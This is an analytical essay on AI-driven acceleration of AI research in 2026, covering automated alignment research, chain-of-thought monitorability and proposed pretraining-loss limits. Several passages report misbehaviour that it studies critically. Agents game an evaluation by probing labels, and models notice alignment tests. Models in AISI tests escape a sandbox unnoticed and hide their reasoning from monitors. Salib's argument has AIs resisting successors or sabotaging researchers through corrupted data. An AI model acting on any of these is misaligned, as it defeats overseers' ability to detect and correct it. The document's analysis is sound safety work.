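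*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 models that OpenAI had plotted. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give a speedup of four to ten times. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Starting from a log-perplexity of 0.76, reaching the middle of that range would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and data, would have predicted a slowdown.

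Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that mostly public information can explain the bend without AI having sped up AI research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw suggested that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human ideas, and then used a stock of chips that had kept growing. gw did not claim to know that this was true, but called it the hypothesis to beat.

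If two years of delayed progress arrive within six months, on top of the six months' progress that would have happened anyway, the rate for those months is five times normal, which is within the range of four to ten. OpenAI's values also suggest that loss hardly moved for a long time, which would make any recovery look steep. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, as much as the first fitted line falls in the whole period up to 2026.

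The timing also favours gw. A large training run takes three or four months, so the researchers behind a model from March 2026 had settled most of its design by the end of 2025. Judging by Anthropic's figures, agents were then only beginning to change how much code people produced. Agents had more time to contribute to the models that came later in 2026, but OpenAI's data can't separate their contribution from that of bigger runs. The data do establish that pretraining still has room to improve, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took them as rare confirmation of this from inside a closed laboratory. This matters for the growth claim because a feedback loop in AI research needs improvements left to find.

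### Why loss and benchmarks disagree

Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. He reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised scores on the ECI while hardly changing the loss. He still considered loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

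Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's. METR thought part of the difference might come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The two curves aren't directly comparable because the companies measured loss on different text.

The companies' results are therefore puzzling in opposite ways. Anthropic's benchmark scores accelerated strongly and its loss only somewhat, while OpenAI's loss accelerated enormously but the general capability indexes, including METR's own METR Capability Index, show no acceleration at the time. METR staff had already been warning about measurement for other reasons. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

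On 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and a colleague offered a hypothesis for the mismatch between OpenAI's loss and its capability scores in an unfinished METR note, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes. A model's score depends both on how well it predicts text and on how well it uses a long output to reason through a problem. Benchmarks usually don't limit how much a model writes, so better reasoning can raise scores while the loss stays the same. OpenAI may have improved mostly text prediction in some years and mostly reasoning in others, in which case overall capability could have risen smoothly even though the loss fell unevenly.

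If it is right, neither measure is enough by itself. The loss alone would not have shown the arrival of reasoning models, and in 2026 the indexes alone would not have shown the recovery in pretraining. A company could also speed up on either measure by shifting staff and chips from one stage of training to the other, without making discoveries any faster.

### Research without an answer key

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to score. A self-sustaining loop also needs what Lambert called messy work, such as deciding which questions are worth asking and whether a result means anything.

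In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model completed any task to the standard Epoch expects from an employee. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On the research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying which findings mattered. They also rated their own work higher than better work done by people.

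A bias towards the models' own work would be a serious fault in an automated laboratory. If agents propose thousands of changes to a model and other agents choose among them, progress depends on those choices, and the bias would persist through every round. People can still correct it as long as they make the final decisions, but then the loop can go only as fast as they can decide.

The two leading models in the test have about the same ECI score but were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's real work. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on AECI, a close relative of that index. AECI could therefore rise at 1.9 times its old rate while progress on the work that matters most for the loop is considerably faster or slower than that.

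Epoch AI's result shows that models fall short of a good employee at open-ended research, but not how quickly they are closing the gap. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one of the tasks, the analysis of a data centre. Agents can also speed up research a good deal without being good at all of it. The sceptics' case that the loop will not close is stronger than their case that it has not begun to help. Extrapolations of Anthropic's automation figures suggest that the loop will close. One that Mowshowitz quotes has Claude leading the company's internal research by the middle of 2027, and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. These extrapolations assume that the remaining work is like the work that agents have already taken over, which Epoch AI's results give reason to doubt.

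### Three explanations with the same first year

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thought METR's evidence made the first link look much stronger than he had believed, because progress on the index that used to take about two years had brought far more extra labour than he would have expected.

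The evidence for the second link is thinner. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. For example, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute would cap research at twice its starting pace, and algorithmic progress at Anthropic seems to have at least reached that pace. But a cap at five or ten times the starting pace would not be visible yet.

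Davidson also noted that a sceptic who doubts the first link may have to accept a stronger third link. If AI labour did not cause the faster progress, the same research effort must be yielding more than it used to, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster. gw's account of OpenAI suggests another exception, since old discoveries that reach a model late also look like high returns. Davidson concluded that an intelligence explosion had become more likely but was still uncertain.

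The difficulty is that quite different processes produce the same number after a year. Here are three, with invented figures for the pace of progress relative to the old rate:

| Half-year | One-off speed-up from better tools | Self-sustaining loop | Catching up on unused compute and old ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Second | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Average, year one | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
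| Third | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fourth | 1.9 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Average, year two | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

The first-year average equals METR's estimate in all three cases. Comparing the two halves of that year would distinguish the cases if the measurements were exact, but METR's interval for the whole year runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and half-year estimates would be less precise. A second year of data would probably distinguish them, since 1.0 and 3.6 both lie outside that interval. By then, a company in the middle column would be making more than three years of progress in one year.

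The data that could shorten the wait most is a dated list of the improvements that went into each model, showing when each was first proposed and whether a person or an agent proposed it. If gw is right, most of what improved OpenAI's models in early 2026 dates from 2024 and 2025. If the loop is working, the gap between proposal and use should be shrinking, and agents should be proposing a growing share of the ideas that still work at full scale.

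Companies could also publish how much compute they spend on each training run and on experiments, alongside the resulting model's score. dprkay could not tell whether Mythos Preview jumped ahead because of its size or because the smaller models before and after it had received less compute than the trend predicted. Published training compute would have settled this. Companies could report staff numbers too, since a research group that doubles in size should speed up with or without AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic also tested their models on the same unseen text, their loss curves would be comparable.

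None of this would show how much of the speed-up AI causes. To measure that, a company would have to run an experiment, such as giving randomly chosen teams last year's models for a few months and comparing what they discover with what other teams discover. This would be expensive, and METR has found that developers don't like to work without AI. Varying compute budgets in the same way, as Ho and Whitfill proposed, would test the second link.

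The growth claim still depends most on r, the returns to research effort, which economists have estimated only from years when people did the research. A company could re-estimate r every few months, at a given level of compute, by counting its agents' labour along with its employees', and check whether r stays above 1 as agents take over more of the work. If r falls to 1 or below, the acceleration of 2026 will level off, even if AI ends up doing all of the research.

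## 2026: whether alignment work keeps up when AI systems build their successors

An AI system that trains a successor faces the problem its own developers faced, because the new model may end up with different goals. A seed AI could, in principle, keep its goals while rewriting the rest of itself. An agent at an AI company can't read its goals out of its own weights and copy them into a successor, so it would have to solve the alignment problem to pass them on.

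### Would an AI want a successor?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued from this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. (He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.) People who expect AIs to improve themselves usually reason that more ability helps with almost any goal. They also think that a more capable AI with different goals threatens whoever made it, and Salib pointed out that this is just as true when the maker is an AI.

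His example is an AI that makes paper clips. It builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the stronger one starts taking apart the first one's hardware. Giving both AIs the same job doesn't solve the problem. If training rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, they become rivals. Even with a shared reward, an AI may learn to pursue something that only accompanied the reward in training. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Similarly, the first paper clip AI might come to care about bending wire, and its successor about casting metal, because casting makes more clips. The company would call the successor an improvement, but the first AI would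 have good reason to prevent it.

Salib thought the outcome depends on the order in which AIs become able to see this danger, improve AI, and align the improved AI. He expected them to gain the abilities in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at about the human level would then see the danger before it could remove it. He predicted that progress would level off there, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people a chance to solve alignment first. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, that would also be good news, because people can already improve AI and so should be close to solving alignment.

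Salib's argument cleverly uses one half of the classic argument against the other. It works best against the older picture, in which the AI decides whether to improve itself, but in automated research the company makes that decision. Salib saw this gap and warned that people could waste the opportunity by pushing AI past the human level themselves, including by letting millions of human-level copies work together. AI companies are trying to do roughly this. Agents that can explain Salib's argument still help build their successors when asked, and progress at Anthropic has sped up instead of levelling off. That counts against his prediction more than his reasoning, since today's agents may not have the lasting goals he assumes.

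### Solving the problem, or accepting the risk

Unlike Salib, Yudkowsky and Soares take the usual view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. They do so in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page in the online supplement to their book. It suggests that an AI produced by today's training methods might work out how to build a much more comprehensible kind of AI, one able to understand itself. That would remove the obstacle of unreadable weights from the second generation onwards. The first AI would still have to know its own goals accurately enough to build them into its successor.

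An AI could also choose improvements that are unlikely to change its goals, such as faster chips, better tools, or temporary copies of itself. Salib answered that copies would compete with one another if each copy's goals referred to itself, that getting better hardware might mean building a chip factory, which people would notice, and that just running much faster could change a system's priorities. The hardware objection is now much weaker, because AI companies are buying the chips and running the copies themselves.

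The other reply is that an AI might accept the risk because refusing would not save it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values a successor that shares its goals at 1 and any other successor at 0. If it refuses to help, the company trains the successor anyway, and there is a 2% chance that the goals match. If it helps and quietly steers the training, the chance is 20%. Refusing is the better choice only if it prevents the successor from being trained at all.

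Salib thought a small group of AIs might save people from building superintelligence. They could cooperate more easily than people do, for instance by showing each other their code, and they could hold back human researchers by corrupting data, adding bugs and producing misleading results. But systems able to do this would already be outside human control, and they could use the same methods to shape a successor instead of stopping it. Shaping a successor this way is the "poisoning" that Chan and colleagues worry about, and it also happens in the bad ending of *AI 2027*. A model that writes or selects training data can also unintentionally pass its own faults on to the model trained on that data.

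### Using the agents to do alignment work

Salib's point also gives some reason for hope. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an April 2025 essay, Carlsmith observes that AIs that escaped human control would eventually have to solve alignment for themselves. He therefore thinks somebody will probably have AIs capable of excellent alignment research for at least some time before a loss of control. The difficulty is getting them to do it safely and on people's behalf.

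Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls the target an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that it can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an alignment MVP, and that it would make the remaining work much faster. People could evaluate its research as it came out and step in when they found a problem, rather than handing everything over.

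*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes and then criticises a gradualist plan for moving from one generation of AI to the next. People and the current agents together estimate how likely it is that the next model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. If the evidence is good enough, the company puts the next model to work, including on the evidence for the model after it. The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming and that each step is small enough for the current agents to handle.

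How well automated alignment research works depends on whether people can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith is most optimistic about alignment work that resembles ordinary science, where researchers can run experiments or test predictions. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, which people have to judge mostly by thinking about it, as they do in philosophy, where agreement is rare and progress is hard to see. He would automate the experimental work first, then use it to improve the methods for checking everything else, such as having AIs help people find mistakes in other AIs' output. But he doubts that such help would let a randomly chosen online worker judge new research in string theory.

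Carlsmith thinks the plan has "a real shot" but could easily fail. Scheming AIs might sabotage the research or withhold their best work, and companies might not give it enough time, staff or compute. He has no clever answer to a lack of time, and says that holding back capabilities remains extremely important.

### What automated alignment researchers have done

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a test of the hopeful case. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem that stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A small model, acting as the supervisor, labels a set of examples and makes many mistakes. A larger model learns from those labels. The goal is to get the larger model to perform as well as it would with correct labels.

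The score is the share of the gap that a method closes. For example, if the small model is right 60% of the time and the larger one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets it to 75% scores 0.75. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, reached 0.97 in five days. They used about 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

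People chose the problem and how to score it, and they gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and got worse results. That supports Lambert's argument that many copies of one model contribute less than the same number of different researchers, although here a few sentences of human guidance were enough to fix the problem.

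The result has some serious limits:

- The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test was partly something they practised on.
- They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change a single answer, see whether the score went up, and so learn the correct label.
- The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code.
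- When the researchers adapted one of the top methods to a full-sized Claude model and Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their adaptation was at fault.

The agents scored almost perfectly on small models, but there was no measurable gain at full size, which is a reason for caution about such scores. The result is also a small example of the problem that sceptics raise about compute limits, since the agents searched where experiments need little compute.

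In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's rules. The agents worked on small models and were scored by public tests. They found improvements for all ten, and these carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had never seen. Experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The new training methods may also have made the models less capable. The models became worse at following precise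 instructions in all ten cases, and the check for lost ability could miss drops of around ten points.

Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment close to the real case of a model aligning its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The finished model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is the best evidence so far that one generation can do useful alignment work on the next. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result is weak evidence about a successor much stronger than its trainer.

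### Why capability may pull ahead

Both experiments gave the agents a number to improve. Much of alignment research has no such number, which is central to the worry that it won't keep up. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research. Agents can try thousands of changes to a program and keep the ones that pass its tests, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is honest when it matters or would let people correct it. Researchers also haven't settled conceptual questions, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

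Where alignment tests exist, a capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When Anthropic audited its Mythos Preview model, the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but researchers who examined its internal activity found signs that it suspected a test in 29%. Suppressing that activity made the model behave slightly worse. Recognising a test can therefore help a model pass an alignment test, though it wouldn't help a student pass a mathematics exam.

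Lermen overstates the contrast when he says that models can't fake high performance, because the agents in the April experiment did so repeatedly on a task with a clear numerical score. Carlsmith notes that companies need to solve this problem to automate many kinds of valuable work, so alignment research will benefit from the money they spend on it. But he adds that the solutions might come too late in an intelligence explosion to help.

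A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gave a better reason for the asymmetry between capabilities and alignment. Even if its tests are misleading, a company eventually learns whether its models are capable by seeing whether customers pay for them. It can then recover from a mistake and try again. Alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong, and a large enough mistake may be permanent. This applies the "one attempt" argument to research methods instead of to superintelligence itself.

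Lermen gives two further reasons to expect trouble. The first is the amount of work people would have to check. Ten thousand agents, each writing a thousand tokens a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could get through about a hundred million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grows with the world's supply of compute, the share would fall to about one in a million within four years. People wouldn't need to read everything, but somebody has to choose what they see. If AI chooses, it must already be trustworthy, but the research is meant to produce trustworthy AI. The second reason is that people tend to stop checking a process that has worked well the first few times.

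His other reason is that a fast loop leaves less time to study each system. His equation corresponds to r = 1, so it doesn't show that the loop would accelerate, but steady growth at a high enough rate would also leave little time.

### Mistakes that nobody intends

Automated alignment research can go wrong without sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest agents could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous model is safe. Training that rewards agents for work people approve of removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

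They are especially worried about how people combine the evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of missing a scheming model. If the studies were independent, the chance that all ten miss it would be about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and every study fails if that assumption is wrong. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that it is wrong, the chance of missing the model is at least one in twenty. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions like this, so ten thousand studies by copies of one model could be much weaker evidence than they appear. It is hard to estimate how much their assumptions overlap.

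In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible ether until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. They could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but a company that relies on a mistaken safety assessment may have deployed the model before anyone finds the error. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because published tests could show which fixes worked. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They also say that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to fix one would then take much longer.

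### Ten times as fast and three times as fast

Suppose that before automation, a new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and its alignment work takes 9 months. If agents then make capability work 10 times as fast and alignment work 3 times as fast, the next generation would take 1.2 months to build, but its alignment work would take 3 months.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
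| Building the next generation | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| Alignment work for that generation | 9 months | 3 months |
| Result | 3 months to spare | 1.8 months short |

Alignment research is faster than ever, but it falls further behind with each generation. After six months, the company has built five generations and finished the alignment work for two. It could finish the alignment work for each generation before building the next by spending three months on each, which is still four times the old pace. But after six months, a rival that didn't wait would be three generations ahead.

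The numbers are invented, and a speed-up of 10 times is far more than anyone has measured. The comparison also assumes that each generation needs the same amount of new alignment work. If methods carried over well enough to cut this work from 9 months to 3.6, the company would keep up even at these speeds. If stronger models were harder to test, it would fall behind faster. The company could also move agents and compute from capability to alignment, so the gap depends partly on its managers' priorities.

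An average speed-up also doesn't show which work has become faster. If AI did two-thirds of the alignment work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go three times as fast, and better agents couldn't speed it up further until they took over some of the remaining third. That third would probably include the conceptual questions and the final judgement about whether a model is safe. Finally, the example counts work as done when the agents finish it, even if it is wrong. If Bowkis and colleagues are correct, a company could believe its alignment work had kept up when it had not.

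At present, the safety of the leading models doesn't depend mainly on alignment work. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. If automated research removes these limits on capability, as it is meant to, Anthropic will need much stronger evidence that its alignment training or safeguards work to make the same claim about later models.

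## 2026: what people can see of the process, and the risk of takeover

Once AI models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, safety will depend on people noticing a misaligned system in time and being able to stop it. In the seed AI story they could do neither, because one program improved itself within weeks or hours. Automated research happens in the data centres of well-known companies, which may make it much easier to watch, depending on how much developers can see of their AI systems and how much outsiders know about what the developers are doing.

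### What developers see of their AI systems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers usually have one AI model monitor another that is working as an agent. The monitor reads the commands the agent runs and often its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

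An automated laboratory could in some ways be easier to supervise than a human one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents leave long logs of their work, and that a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept.

The December results suggest that this advantage is shrinking. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it warned about the problem in May.

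One of those properties is that models have to write their reasoning down to solve hard problems. AISI tested this with mathematics questions that models had to answer without writing out any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can't see a plan that the model never wrote out.

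Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often models leave subjects out without being told.

The most worrying result came from a test in which AISI researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with fewer than 15% for earlier models. The rate has not risen steadily, since it was 32% for the newest model tested, whose developer AISI did not name. Mythos 5.2, a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about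 16% of the total. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

These results show what models can do when asked to evade a monitor, but don't show that they would do so unasked. They matter for automated research because the same progress that makes models better seems to make their reasoning harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, found that models with lower pretraining loss reason better without writing anything down. Some changes in network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can give a model more control over what its chain of thought shows.

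draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that lower loss goes with more unwritten reasoning. The post also mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs its calculations through the same layers several times and so can do more thinking before it produces a word. If automated research speeds up pretraining, tries out many new designs and relies more on text written by models, it will push on every one of these causes at once.

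People also have more to check. Chan and colleagues' March paper uses "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents widen the gap by producing more code and experiments, and by making each decision more important if progress speeds up. They could narrow it by taking over routine work, freeing researchers to check more, or by making fewer mistakes than people. At Anthropic the average coder merges about eight times as much code as before 2025. A reviewer who could once read all of a colleague's code would now, at the same speed, read about an eighth of it, and may have less of the expertise that comes from writing code.

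A system with bad goals is still less likely to go unnoticed in automated research than in seed AI, because developers can test a series of models and read some of each one's reasoning. But it is more likely to go unnoticed than when people do the research themselves, and this difference grows as the models improve.

### What outsiders see of developers

A seed AI project needed a few clever programmers and some computers, so a government might not have known about it. OpenAI and Anthropic are well known, and outsiders can estimate how many chips their data centres hold and how many researchers they employ. The companies now also publish figures on how much of the work their agents do.

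A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or running a million AI researchers. Companies use their strongest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn in their September 2026 policy paper that these companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. Anthropic made a similar point in June about agreements to pause, saying that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that anyone who quietly carried on could inherit the lead (quoted in The Executive Brief, *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*).

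Much of what outsiders know is what companies have chosen to tell them. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside measurement so far, but Anthropic redacted parts of it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Redactions can also hide bad news. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples that the public version left out. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November, he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

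Staff are another source of information, since they can report anything alarming they see. But if agents replace most of the researchers, fewer people will know what is going on. The March paper raises the possibility that decisions to build dangerous systems will end up with a handful of people who answer to almost nobody.

Two American states have passed laws that require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.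 It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Neither law was written to detect an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that current reporting rules either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify which figures companies must report. A company could comply fully while its agents went from doing a quarter of its research to nearly all of it, as long as no reportable incident occurred. By the time one did, 72 hours might be a long time to wait for a report.

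Outsiders would still learn more about an automated laboratory than about a seed AI in somebody's basement. That lowers the risk of a takeover only if what they learn makes them act, and knowing only how many chips and staff the laboratory has probably wouldn't.

### What companies could report

The March paper proposes measures that would show more. It lists fourteen, covering how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and how well people oversee it. These are some of the more useful ones:

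| Measure | What a change could reveal | Who should track it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes on computing and other capital | Whether machines are replacing researchers | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
| How a company divides its compute among different uses | Whether more of it is running AI researchers | Companies and governments; outsiders can estimate it |
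| How researchers spend their time | Whether people are still checking the work | Companies |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still decide what matters | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert oversight | Whether misaligned behaviour is becoming common | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
| Later reviews of what oversight missed | Whether the checking works | Companies |

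No single figure is enough. Spending might shift towards compute, for example, because chips got cheaper or because a company started a larger training run. But if AI is making more of the important decisions while reviewers are finding more defects in its work, the combination would be alarming. The paper also recommends that companies track whether agents speed up safety research as much as capability research. Those measurements would replace the invented speed-ups of ten and three in the last section.

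Some measures, such as staff surveys, are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The results of Anthropic's survey differed widely from other evidence. Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI would be better, but they take much more work.

In September, a larger group, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved from measuring to policy. Their proposals therefore have support from people at two of the companies that would be regulated. The group wants governments to require standard reports on how companies split their AI research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate the returns to research effort. The group also suggests putting auditors inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

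Detecting the start of an explosion would be of little use without a way to slow it. Chan and colleagues therefore propose limiting how much capabilities may grow in a given period and requiring companies to meet safety requirements before they continue. Governments could work out in advance how to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, and could require companies to run automated research on networks with no outside connection. Countries would need ways to check that others were keeping to an agreement. All of these measures have to be in place before an explosion starts, because progress during one would be faster than ordinary lawmaking.

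The proposals carry their own risk, which the September paper acknowledges. A government with the power to slow AI research could slow every company except one it favoured. A country that saw a rival pulling ahead might also threaten to attack before the lead became decisive. The temptation to strike first existed before automated research, but a feedback loop that could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one makes it stronger.

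### A limit based on pretraining loss

Pachocki made a more specific proposal in November. He wants companies to agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a replacement for monitors that read the chain of thought. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoping that the field will agree to limits like these.

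A limit on how far loss can fall is appealing because falling loss is one cause of weaker monitoring, and the limit would hold it back until something better replaced the monitors. The limit would also apply whether people or agents had found the improvements, so nobody would have to decide how automated a company's research was.

Comparing companies by their models' loss is hard because loss is an average over tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If the first splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its average loss is 0.77. If the second splits it into 1,700, its average is 0.59. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities between about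 0.68 and 0.7, so the second model would have passed that range and the first would not have reached it, even though the models are equally good.

This problem has a fairly simple solution. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble a shared set of text, test everyone's models on it, and measure loss per word. They worry more about cheating. A company could train an excellent model that never uses the letter Z, and its measured loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice that, but other tricks are subtler, and it may sometimes be unclear whether a company is cheating or has changed its methods.

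A more serious difficulty with a loss limit is that models can improve a great deal while their loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. A loss limit would have allowed all of that progress.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, capability at a fixed loss has risen 52% as fast as capability at their frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't sure that it does, and companies under a limit would have every reason to put more effort into the stages of training that it didn't cover.

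Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan agreed that AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of his reply, two of them are that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train the next model.

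The second of these could bring back the sudden jump that gradualists thought unlikely. Suppose AI's ability would normally double every four months, and a limit halves this pace for a year. Ability then rises 2.8-fold instead of eightfold. If researchers keep making discoveries they can't yet use, the missing factor of 2.8 could arrive during one training run once the limit ends or somebody breaks it. Christiano had said that a stored-up gain arriving all at once was one of the things that would make him expect a fast takeoff. A rival that had never agreed to the limit would also benefit from stealing the discoveries.

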